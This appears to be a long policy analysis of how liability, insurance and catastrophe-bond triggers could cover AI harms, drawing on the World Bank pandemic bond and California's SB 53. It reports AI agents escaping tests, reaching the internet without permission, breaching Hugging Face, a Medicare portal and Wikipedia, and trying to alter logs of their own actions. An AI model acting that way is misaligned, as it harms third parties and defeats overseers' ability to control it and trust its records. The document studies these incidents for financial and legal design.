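The amount owed for an AI harm is not fixed when the harm begins. Courts in different countries award very different sums for similar deaths. The cost of stolen data depends on what the thief later does with it, and a factory that stops for a day may make up the lost sales the following week. A near miss causes no loss but may show that a disaster is more likely than people thought.

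The Hugging Face breach was a serious incident without an obvious price. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. When the company published it, staff were still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data. They had also rebuilt the compromised machines and begun replacing credentials, which took staff time at least. The $100m is a request from the chief executive, so it is weak evidence of what the company lost.

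The measurable damage was even smaller in the Medicare case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes government documents that rate the incident "low" in impact and report no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. But the breach led to a taskforce and a rapid review, and gave the government another reason to propose an AI safety law. A contract that paid for measured damage would have paid very little for this breach, even though it was one of the most consequential AI incidents of the year.

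Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits in *Understanding AI risk* (2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises his results. Reported cases grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on the database. At those rates, the count would multiply by between 3.7 and 11 over five years. Eling warns that the figures also reflect reporting habits, wider use of AI and changes in what the databases cover, and that readers should not treat them as actuarial loss estimates.

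An actuary would need to know the size of each loss and the number of systems in use, which such counts leave out. If reported incidents rise by 40% in a year when the number of systems in use doubles, reported incidents per system fall by 30%. A database can also give a trivial event and a grave one an entry each. The OECD's incident monitor has an AI-generated entry on the Hugging Face breach, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), which classes the breach as harm to property but gives no sum of money in its summary. The monitor also has an entry for a ChatGPT outage, *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), although, according to the entry, the outage itself caused no harm under the monitor's definition.

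Eling also found that, in the OECD data, physical harm was more than twice as common for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. This difference may not justify an insurance discount for supervision, because the two groups may contain different kinds of machines. If the unsupervised systems include more vehicles and robots, for example, they would cause more injuries whether or not a person was watching.

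Eling considers some AI risks manageable, such as operational errors with clear causes and limited losses. He considers it much harder to insure failures that hit many organisations at once, losses with unclear responsibility, and extreme scenarios with little history. He thinks capital-market instruments could become more important alongside insurance. Most of the losses that would bankrupt a frontier developer are of the kinds he considers harder to insure.

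Better records would help estimate how often small incidents happen, but even complete records would include few or no $100bn losses. CSIS wants the US standards agency NIST to run an incident database modelled on aviation's reporting system, and calls this the cheapest of its four proposals. It also notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

### Who caused it

When a borrower defaults, the loan contract states who owes the bank money, but an AI harm can involve a long chain of companies and people. For example, a software firm might build an appointment-booking agent for hospitals on a frontier developer's model. A criminal emails the hospital hidden instructions, a receptionist asks the agent to deal with the inbox, and the agent deletes patient records. An outside evaluator had tested the model and missed the weakness. The hospital could blame the developer, the software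 firm, the evaluator or the criminal, and the first three could each blame the others or the receptionist. The criminal is most at fault but is probably anonymous and has no money, so the hospital's lawyers will look for a defendant who can pay, often the developer.

Insurers can also dispute which of them should pay for an AI harm, while the victim waits for payment. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. They found that which policy applies depends on how the cause is described. A false legal citation from a chatbot can count as professional negligence, while a fake video of an executive can count as crime or as a cyber incident.

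The chain of responsibility at Hugging Face was unusually short because OpenAI had built the models and was running the test itself. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and the main model was internal. Both models belonged to OpenAI, so the split did not affect who was responsible. If the models had come from two companies, each company could have disputed its share of the damage.

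Criminal misuse raises the further question of what the model added. Let p₀ be the chance that an attack succeeds without the model and p₁ the chance with it. Among successful attacks, the share that the model made possible is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If an AI model raises the chance of a harm from 10% to 30%, two-thirds of the resulting risk is attributable to the model. If it raises the chance from 20% to 30%, the share is one-third. Civil courts in the United States generally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Under that test, if the developer was also at fault, a victim in the first case could recover the full loss, while a victim in the second could recover nothing. The developer's liability jumps from zero to the full loss once the model more than doubles the chance of harm.

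Nobody can observe p₀ for a particular attack. Experts would have to estimate it from experiments that compare people with and without the model, and they would probably disagree. A developer could also argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model, or a free one that anyone can download, which raises p₀ and reduces the developer's share. This argument becomes stronger whenever a competitor catches up, even if the developer's model has not changed. The problem hardly affects the Hugging Face case, because no human attacker was involved and the breach would not have happened without OpenAI's models.

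### Fault, causation and defect

Under negligence law, the person harmed has to prove that the developer took too little care and that this caused the damage. The evidence of fault in the Hugging Face case is stronger than most claimants could expect to have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious the agents' activity was. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have detected the breach as unsafe.

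A claimant would argue that OpenAI had the right precaution and left it off. In its first public account of its role, OpenAI (2026) said it did so deliberately, to find out how well the models could hack. Regulators and safety researchers want developers to run such tests, so a court would have to decide how much protection a dangerous test needs, with little case law to guide it. The outside investigation does not answer that question because, as Greenblatt points out, METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the compromise. Those topics are close to what a court would most need to know, which is whether OpenAI was careless and how much damage it did.

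Product liability depends on whether the product was defective rather than whether its maker was careless. If a car has faulty brakes, an engineer can point to the broken part. But a model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations has no broken part, and the ability that caused the harm may be one that customers pay for. Security teams, for example, buy models to find weaknesses in software.

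The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, counts software as a product. It lets a court presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. But it compensates only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it. It also covers only products on the market, and the main model in the breach was never meant for release.

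Under strict liability, a defendant pays whether or not it was careful, so claimants would not have to prove fault. They would still have to prove causation and the amount of their loss.

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) relied on this section when it sued OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's claim that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

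But the suit is a weak test of compensation. The agents did not hack LASST, which claims harm because it had to divert staff to explain the incident to regulators and the public. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that the group wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and change how the company works. An instrument that paid only after an award of damages would therefore pay nothing even if LASST won. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Playtech reports that Hugging Face itself decided not to sue, because its chief executive thought it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight.

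### From the harm to the judgment

A missed loan payment has a date that both sides can look up. An AI incident has at least six dates that can matter: those of the harm, its discovery, its disclosure, its attribution to a particular developer, the legal claim and the judgment. The gaps between these dates differed widely across three cases from 2026. In one of them, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

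| Stage (2026) | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | From April |
| Discovery | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI 19–20 July | OpenAI by 12 August; Services Australia 11 September | Anthropic by 30 July |
| Disclosure | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 10 September to Services Australia; late September to the public | 30 July |
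| Attribution | 20 July, made public on 21 July | In OpenAI's email of 10 September | In Anthropic's own disclosure |
| Claim | 29 September, by LASST | Government examining possible breaches of law in October | None known |

The Hugging Face dates come from the two companies and from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The Medicare dates come from Information Age and from OpenAI's evidence to an Australian parliamentary inquiry, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). None of the three cases had produced a judgment by late November.

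Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, but on 16 July it still did not know which model was responsible. It thought the model could be either a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or a free one. OpenAI, whose own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, provided the answer. If a criminal had run a downloaded model on rented computers, no company would have held matching records, and the attack might never have been attributed.

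In the Medicare case, the victim did not notice the breach for twelve weeks. OpenAI then emailed a public address for security tips, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the message about 36 hours later. Information Age reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. OpenAI had known about the breach for at least four weeks before it sent the email, and Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

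Victims can be slow to respond even after they learn of a breach. An audit summarised in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* found that, between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time. That record predates the OpenAI incident and covers all kinds of breaches, so AI explains only part of the delay in cases like this one.

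The public learned of another case through the press. According to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped and hacked Wikipedia in Germany in spring 2026, and OpenAI had not reported it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company discussed the incident publicly only after a Reuters story in September. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

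More cases may follow. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times, and by early October it had notified more than 100 organisations. Insurers set money aside for losses that have happened but that nobody has yet reported, which they call "incurred but not reported". They estimate the amount from how long similar past claims took to arrive. If 80% of claims usually arrive within a year, for example, an insurer with $40m of claims after one year expects $50m in all and reserves another $10m. Insurers have no reliable pattern of this kind for AI agents.

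Companies also revise their first reports of an incident. On 28 July OpenAI added that its agents had used four accounts on other companies' services during the Hugging Face incident. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, does not consider such corrections a failure if the company dates them and keeps the earlier version visible. They still complicate a contract that has already paid out based on the first version. METR estimates that a full investigation of why a model misbehaved could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

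### Claims-made and occurrence policies

Liability insurers have two ways to decide which year's policy applies. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during its term, however late the claim comes. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during its term, even if the mistake is older, though it may exclude mistakes made before a set "retroactive date". David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, says in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* that cover for professional errors and for directors' decisions, both essential to AI companies, is typically claims-made.

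Suppose a developer buys a $50m policy every calendar year. Its AI agent corrupts a customer's records in June 2026, and the customer notices in January 2027 and sues in March 2028. If the policies are occurrence-based, the 2026 policy pays. If they are claims-made, the 2028 policy pays, unless its retroactive date is later than June 2026.

The choice between occurrence and claims-made cover determines who carries the risk of delay. An occurrence insurer has to hold capital for 2026 incidents long after the year ends, without knowing what claims will arrive. A claims-made insurer can close most of its books when the policy ends, but the developer then depends on finding cover in 2028, when insurers may have heard about the incident and exclude it or charge more. Many policies let the developer report a possible claim early so that it falls under the current policy. This only helps if the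 developer knows about the problem, so OpenAI could not have used it for the Medicare breach in June.

When a company stops buying claims-made cover or merges with another, it can buy an extended reporting period, called tail cover. Halbreich warns that a claim can still go uncovered, because the tail policy may exclude any claim that involves conduct after the merger, while the new policy excludes conduct before it.

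He also describes clauses that treat related claims as one. If one flaw in a model leads to 40 lawsuits between 2026 and 2028, such a clause may assign them all to 2026. The developer then has one $50m limit to cover them, when it might have expected one for each year. This is a serious restriction for a product that repeats its mistakes across thousands of customers.

Even the date of an occurrence can be unclear. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents at the company first exchanged unauthorised messages on 12 May, reached the internet on 26 May and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. If one policy ended on 30 June and another began the next day, the first misconduct and the first damage to an outsider would fall under different policies. An occurrence is even harder to date when a model gets slightly worse every week for eighteen months. Claims-made cover avoids part of this problem, because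 a claim arrives on a definite day.

### How far the contrast holds

This comparison has made bank losses look simpler than they are. The chance of default and the share lost are estimates, and a bank in trouble has reasons to make them optimistic. A bank's reported capital can also exclude publicly disclosed losses. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had about $15bn of losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its entire equity. Accounting rules let it leave these losses out of its capital, though it disclosed them in its published accounts. The dispute over Credit Suisse's CoCos is still in court.

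Some AI incidents, by contrast, leave excellent records. Hugging Face used AI tools to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours, a task it says would usually take days. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach about a day after its first alert. Such records can include every action and often the model's reasoning, and few loan disputes are documented in that much detail. The records may still be unreliable. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to alter logs of their own actions, although the investigators saw no successful change to the main transcripts they studied.

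Access to evidence is therefore a better reason to reject a comparison with banks than the speed of attribution. Bank supervisors can demand a bank's loan files and send inspectors. For now, AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents like these, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes. Australia plans a law that would require them to report such incidents immediately and would create a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. If other countries did the same, companies would disclose incidents sooner, but disputes over causation and the value of the harm would remain.

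Bank losses and AI harms differ in who bears the loss, whatever the disclosure rules. A bad loan makes a bank poorer even if the bank hides it, but a developer that harms strangers may never become poorer as a result, however well it keeps its accounts.

### What an instrument has to allow for

Because the harm starts outside the developer, a contract has to refer to that harm, or to an official finding about it, rather than to the developer's equity. An independent party needs the right to see the developer's logs to check the facts. The contract should set out that right before an incident, while the developer still wants investors' money.

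The parties could limit arguments about the value of a loss by agreeing on fixed amounts in advance, such as a sum for each day that a hospital cannot treat patients. The amounts would be too high for some victims and too low for others, but victims could be paid without a trial over each loss. A near miss leaves nobody to compensate, so it could instead raise the price of the developer's next contract or require the developer to accept an inspection.

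The contract also has to state whose conduct it covers. Cover limited to products on sale would have excluded all three cases in the table, because each happened during a developer's internal testing or research. The contract needs separate rules for misuse by customers, attacks that use a stolen copy of the model, and cases in which the model contributed only a third of the risk. In those last cases, a payment proportional to the model's contribution would avoid an all-or-nothing payout.

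Delay has a direct cost. Suppose investors put up $1bn for three years and an incident happens in the last month. In the Hugging Face case, the developer was publicly identified within ten days, but the Medicare breach took more than three months to become public, and a lawsuit could take years. If investors want 5% a year above the risk-free rate for leaving their money at risk, holding it for two extra years costs $100m, even if no one ever proves a claim. A contract could reduce that cost by paying out part of the money within weeks, based on preliminary facts, and holding back only enough to cover the claims still in dispute. It would then need a way to recover payments if the first account turned out to be incomplete, as happened at OpenAI.

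## Triggers that decide when money is released

A trigger is the event or measurement that releases money or converts a security under a contract. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a proposal for catastrophe bonds issued by AI developers, compares triggers that depend on court decisions, measured events and industry-wide claims. It also suggests a hybrid in which money moves into escrow (an account that neither side controls) when a failure is detected and is released if liability is found. A trigger could instead depend on the developer's own losses or on a regulator's declaration.

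| Trigger | What it depends on | Who decides | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | Damages that a court orders the developer to pay | Judge or jury, then appeal courts | Years |
| Developer's actual loss | Judgments, settlements and legal costs | The developer's accountants and an outside claims reviewer | Months for the first costs, years for the total |
| Measured event | A number, such as hours of hospital downtime | A calculation agent named in the contract | Days or weeks, if the data exist |
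| Industry-wide losses | AI losses added up across all developers | A firm that collects claims data | Months or years |
| Regulator's declaration | A finding that an incident fits a legal definition | A public agency | Days, or never |
| Escrow, then release | A measured event, then a finding of liability | The calculation agent, then a court | Days to lock the money, years to release it |

Court awards and actual losses are indemnity triggers, because the payout depends on what the covered party owes or loses. A measured event is a parametric trigger, and an industry-wide loss total is an index trigger.

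### Basis risk

Basis risk is the chance that the payout does not match the loss, in either direction. Suppose serious harm occurs in 1% of years. The trigger fires in 70% of those years, and it also fires wrongly in 0.5% of the years without harm. The yearly chance of a payout is

0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.01195,

or about 1.2%. Real harm accounts for 0.7 percentage points of that, so about 59% of payouts follow real harm and 41% are false alarms. In 30% of the harmful years, the victims get nothing.

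The false alarms are so common because harmless years outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. If harm occurred in only 0.1% of years, just 12% of payouts from the same trigger would follow real harm. Disasters that could bankrupt a large developer are presumably rare, so a trigger for them needs a very low rate of false alarms.

A stricter trigger has fewer false alarms but misses more harm. In the original example, if the trigger fired wrongly in 0.1% of harmless years, 83% of payouts would follow real harm even if half of the harmful years went unpaid.

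Investors lose money in a false alarm, so they charge for that risk in advance. In the first example, they expect to lose 1.2% a year, although only 0.7% goes towards real harm. When the trigger misses a real harm, the loss falls on the victims, who have no part in negotiating the contract.

The amount released can also be wrong. A trigger that releases a fixed $500m pays ten times what a $50m loss requires, but only a tenth of what a $5bn loss requires. Contracts can reduce this error by increasing the payout in steps as the measurement rises.

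Nobody knows the true percentages for an AI trigger, because there is no record of $100bn AI losses to test it against. Modellers can test a hurricane trigger against more than a century of storms.

### Court awards and the developer's own losses

AI Frontiers expects a trigger tied to court-awarded damages to be accurate but slow, leaving victims unpaid and investors uncertain until the court rules. Such a trigger accurately measures legal liability, which can differ widely from harm. If a hospital loses $200m but can't prove which model was responsible, the court awards no damages, so the trigger releases no money.

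A trigger that counts only court awards also excludes settlements. Suppose a developer could settle every claim for $900m. It would have to pay that from its own funds, whereas a judgment for the same sum would release the investors' money. The developer therefore has a reason to refuse a fair settlement, which would make the victims wait for a trial.

If the trigger is based on the developer's actual losses, including settlements, the developer can settle generously at investors' expense. Suppose it bears the first $1bn of losses and investors bear the next $500m. Once its losses reach $1bn, it has little reason to dispute a doubtful $200m claim, especially if a trial would be embarrassing. Investors would want the right to approve settlements, but because they gain from delay, they might also use that right to hold up valid claims.

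The definition of a loss matters most when the developer is insolvent. If the contract only reimburses money the developer has already paid out, a bankrupt developer that has paid nothing cannot collect, and the victims get nothing. To prevent this, the trigger would have to depend on what the developer owes, and the contract would have to send the money to a trustee for the victims. Otherwise the developer's other creditors could claim it.

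### Measured events

Parametric triggers can work very quickly. A Caribbean insurance pool announced within hours of the 2010 Haiti earthquake that it would pay, because the trigger was broadly the earthquake's magnitude, according to the Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly*.

Leung and colleagues point out that a hurricane starts outside the insured companies and that its severity rises with a physical quantity. A fault in a widely used AI model has no such outside cause and no obvious scale of severity comparable to earthquake magnitude. They consider several possible triggers, such as an outage or a return to an earlier version of the model, and find that these may not match the insured losses. They conclude that catastrophe bonds for AI have not appeared because there is no accepted parametric trigger.

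Their analysis concerns businesses that lose money when a shared model fails. A developer's liability to third parties is even harder to measure this way, because an outage may harm no one except the developer's customers, and a model could help someone build a weapon without malfunctioning.

AI Frontiers gives the example of a trigger based on an AI autonomously gaining access to resources above some threshold. The developer's logs would show this quickly, but the developer controls them. Hospitals could report their own downtime, and the developer would find those reports harder to falsify. But hospitals also go offline because of power cuts and ordinary software faults, so someone would still have to connect the downtime to the developer's model. A workable trigger would probably need both kinds of data, with an independent party checking the logs.

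Unlike the sponsor of an earthquake bond, an AI developer can influence whether its bond pays out, because it chooses how many agents to run and with what safeguards. Suppose a bond pays the developer $500m once its agents have entered 1,000 outside computers, and the whole breach would cost it $50m. At 900 computers, the developer would gain financially by letting the breach continue. If the money came from the developer's own collateral instead, the developer would gain by not looking for breaches.

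### The World Bank's pandemic bond

The World Bank tried a parametric trigger for another poorly understood risk. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, the World Health Organization (WHO) put the cost of an effective response at $5m in the first month, according to the Center for Global Development. The estimate rose to $71m three months later and to $490m a month after that. The World Bank wanted money ready before the next outbreak, so it set up a facility for the poorest countries, with donor governments paying the premiums.

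According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the facility obtained up to $425m of cover in July 2017. Of this, $320m came from bonds and $105m from swaps, which are contracts that promise a similar payment without selling a bond. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* lists the modelled risks and prices.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and swaps | $225m and $50m | $95m and $55m |
| Diseases | Pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, Lassa, Rift Valley and Crimean-Congo fevers |
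| Modelled chance of a loss | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Price paid to bondholders | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Most that a coronavirus could cost investors | 16.67% of principal | 100% of principal |

Investors were keen to buy. The bank first offered 12.25% to 13% on Class B and sought at least $25m, but sold $95m of bonds at 11.5%.

Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) describes a 386-page prospectus with a long and complex list of triggers. For a coronavirus, an outbreak had to meet all of these conditions:

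- at least 250 cases in the running total
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth of cases in the eligible countries, as calculated by the modelling firm AIR Worldwide from WHO data

The first test of the Class B bonds was an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Deaths there had passed the level for a 30% payout by December 2018 and reached the level for 60% by June 2019, Artemis reports. The bonds did not pay out because the contract also required 20 deaths in a second country, and the virus had killed only a few people in Uganda. Bondholders kept collecting interest while the outbreak killed more than 1,800 people in a year, according to Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash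 In on Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out*. The facility paid $61.4m towards two Ebola outbreaks in the country from a separate cash fund supplied by donors.

For Covid-19, the contract counted its 12 weeks from 31 December 2019, so they ended on 24 March 2020. AIR's first calculation, reported on 9 April, did not find positive growth. Artemis suggests this may have been because the total included China, where case numbers were falling. AIR's second report, dated 16 April, found that the outbreak had met the growth condition on 31 March.

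The payout was $195.84m, the maximum for a coronavirus. It consisted of all $150m of Class B and 16.67% of the $275m in Class A. The first $63.34m arrived on 24 April, according to the trustee's record in the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)*. The remaining $132.5m, from bondholders, was due on 15 May, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020). The facility gave 64 countries $1m to $15m each and had transferred all the money by 30 September, nine months after the outbreak began.

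In the bond's defence, the countries received nearly twice the $107.2m that donors paid in premiums. The money may also have come early in the poorest countries' own outbreaks, since they had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the trigger was met. This is weak evidence, because countries with few tests report few cases. Mukesh Chawla, the World Bank's adviser on pandemic financing, said the bonds were meant to fill the gap between the first outbreak and large-scale relief.

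The Center for Global Development argued against renewing the facility. It calculated that the required waits and checks took more than 14 weeks, although the facility's brochure had promised money within days. It also thought the World Bank could easily have borne the risk itself, because the bank's payments to poor countries usually changed from year to year by more than the whole sum insured. The second objection does not apply to a developer that could not pay its victims. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the facility alongside three other ways of financing health emergencies and found that design flaws had helped keep them from delivering what they promised. The World Bank let the cover lapse in July 2020.

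A lack of information did not cause the delay, since some investors already expected to lose nearly everything six weeks before the official finding. On 2 March 2020, bids for Class B bonds were as low as 5 cents on the dollar. The 12-week wait and the two-country rule protected investors against paying for small outbreaks. Only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the payout criteria, according to *Consider inequality*, an article on the pandemic's unequal effects. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, wrote that making the bonds attractive to investors "meant designing them to reduce the probability of payout", as quoted in GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*.

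### Letting the developer write the trigger

A developer could define the trigger for a bond before selling it. It knows its systems better than a regulator does, and an official list of bad outcomes would soon be out of date. Defining the trigger would also force the developer to say publicly what it thinks could go wrong. Auditors would rate the definition, and investors would demand a higher return if they found it vague or weak.

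Investors dislike vague triggers, but they like ones that rarely fire. Suppose they can earn 4% a year safely, lose everything if the trigger fires, and want no extra return beyond covering their expected losses. They would need a return of about 6.1% if the trigger had a 2% yearly chance of firing, but only about 4.5% if the chance were 0.5%. On a $500m bond, the developer would save about $8m a year by choosing the trigger that is less likely to fire.

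The developer saves the same amount whether it makes its models safer or defines the trigger so narrowly that most disasters are excluded. An auditor might notice the difference, but investors have no financial reason to object to a narrow definition, and victims have no say in the terms. The Ebola terms had the same weakness.

Issuer-written triggers work well for voluntary cover but badly for compulsory cover. A developer that buys cover voluntarily wants the money to arrive when it is in trouble, while one that buys only because it has to will look for the cheapest trigger that the law accepts.

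No trigger is accepted yet, which is a reason to experiment, and AI Frontiers expects early bonds to use several designs. But if each developer defines its trigger differently, investors can't tell whether a lower yield reflects a safer company or a contract that covers fewer events. A regulator could set a minimum trigger for all developers and let them add their own events.

### Industry-wide losses

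An index trigger can release money without a finding about which developer caused a loss. For US hurricanes, a data firm collects insurers' loss estimates and publishes a total. A similar total for AI would first require a rule for what counts as an AI loss, and many of the insured losses would fall under policies that don't mention AI. Leung and colleagues think bonds, reinsurance pools and public backstops for shared-model failures will become plausible only after insurers have enough incident data to define a trigger.

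When the trigger is industry-wide losses, a bond's payout can differ greatly from its developer's liability. Suppose every developer's bond pays in full when total AI losses in a year pass $5bn. In the first year, developer A causes $3bn of harm and no one else causes any, so A's bond pays nothing. In the second year, A causes $1bn and B causes $5bn, so both bonds pay in full, even though A owes much less than it did the year before.

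AI Frontiers warns that sharing the cost of failures this way could give each developer less reason to be careful, and suggests charging riskier developers more to offset this.

A single company normally can't easily manipulate an index because its own losses are a small part of the total. That protection would be weaker for AI because, as Leung and colleagues note, businesses rely on a few model providers. One developer's settlements could push the index over the threshold, or a delay in reporting them could keep the index below it.

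### A regulator's declaration and California's SB 53

A public agency can act faster than a court and consider facts that a formula leaves out. But it has to decide during a crisis whether particular investors lose their money. The Swiss regulator wrote down Credit Suisse's bonds within days of the bank's final crisis, and a court revoked the order two and a half years later. A developer or its investors could also lobby an agency to declare an incident or not to declare one.

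A precise legal definition would limit the agency's discretion. California has one in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn "in damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

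- gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which the statute defines as any of four events:

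- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "[h]arm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "[l]oss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

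Critical safety incidents differ too much in severity to all release the same sum. If a developer loses control of a model and one person breaks an arm as a result, that is a critical safety incident. If a model causes $900m of property damage and injures nobody, it probably is not, unless the model also deceived its developer, which counts even if the deception does no damage.

The definition also leaves out some of the largest possible losses. It excludes a cyberattack that costs $100bn if a criminal directs the model through every step, because the attack has human supervision and the model has not evaded its user's control. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage. The statute does not specify whether lost income counts, though it could be most of the cost when a factory or a hospital has to close.

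A contract would need to cite the exact section, because the statute's whistleblower provisions define the same term more broadly. Under those provisions, the theft of a model's weights counts if it causes property damage, even if nobody is hurt. The contract should also specify that the wording on the day of sale applies, since a state department will recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027.

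Under SB 53, a developer reports a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it and explains why it qualifies. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The office reviews the report, but no official declares an incident, and the office does not have to confirm or publish anything about the individual case. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will get only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

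Investors therefore could not tell from public records whether the trigger had fired. A contract could require the developer to send its report to a trustee at the same time and let an independent expert check it. The developer would still decide first whether an incident qualifies. A large developer that fails to report risks a civil penalty of at most $1m per violation, which is a weak deterrent if reporting would cost it $500m of collateral.

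The reporting deadline also runs from the discovery of an incident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach about eight weeks after it happened, so a report of a similar incident that did qualify could arrive ten weeks after the harm and still be on time.

### Critical AI Occurrences

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a broader category, the "Critical AI Occurrence", which is an event that caused a catastrophic loss or "easily could have" done so. The criteria might include a monetary threshold, particular technical failures, kinds of threat such as biological weapons, and damage to critical infrastructure. The proposal borrows from the law on nuclear accidents. The developer alone would be liable for harm from a Critical AI Occurrence, without proof of fault and up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance.

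A near miss leaves nobody to compensate, and using one as a payout trigger would also require judging what could have happened. If an AI agent enters a power company's network and then leaves, experts would have to decide whether it could have caused a blackout, and the developer would hire experts who say it couldn't.

But a charge for near misses could reduce the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a disaster would cause $100bn of harm, the developer has $20bn, and 20 near misses happen for every disaster. A charge of $5bn per near miss would average $100bn per disaster, and the developer could afford each charge if near misses were far enough apart. This works only if the precautions that prevent near misses also prevent disasters. The developer would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so outsiders would need to be able to detect them.

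### Escrow first, release later

In AI Frontiers' hybrid, a parametric trigger would put the money in escrow when someone detects a specified technical failure. Investors could then no longer withdraw it, and it would be paid out only after a court confirmed liability. The escrow would keep the money available during litigation, and the court requirement would prevent payment on a false alarm.

It also means victims can go unpaid either because the trigger misses the harm or because a court doesn't find the developer liable. The trigger in the basis-risk example catches 70% of harmful years. If a court later finds the developer liable in 80% of those years, and never in years without harm, the yearly chance of a final payout falls from 1.2% to 0.56%, and every payout follows real harm. But the share of harmful years in which victims go unpaid rises from 30% to 44%.

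The delay is expensive when it happens, but insuring against it costs much less because a lock-up is unlikely. If investors again want an extra 5% a year, locking up $1bn for three years costs $150m. With a 1.2% yearly chance of a lock-up, that adds about $1.8m a year to the price of the bond, compared with an expected loss of $5.6m.

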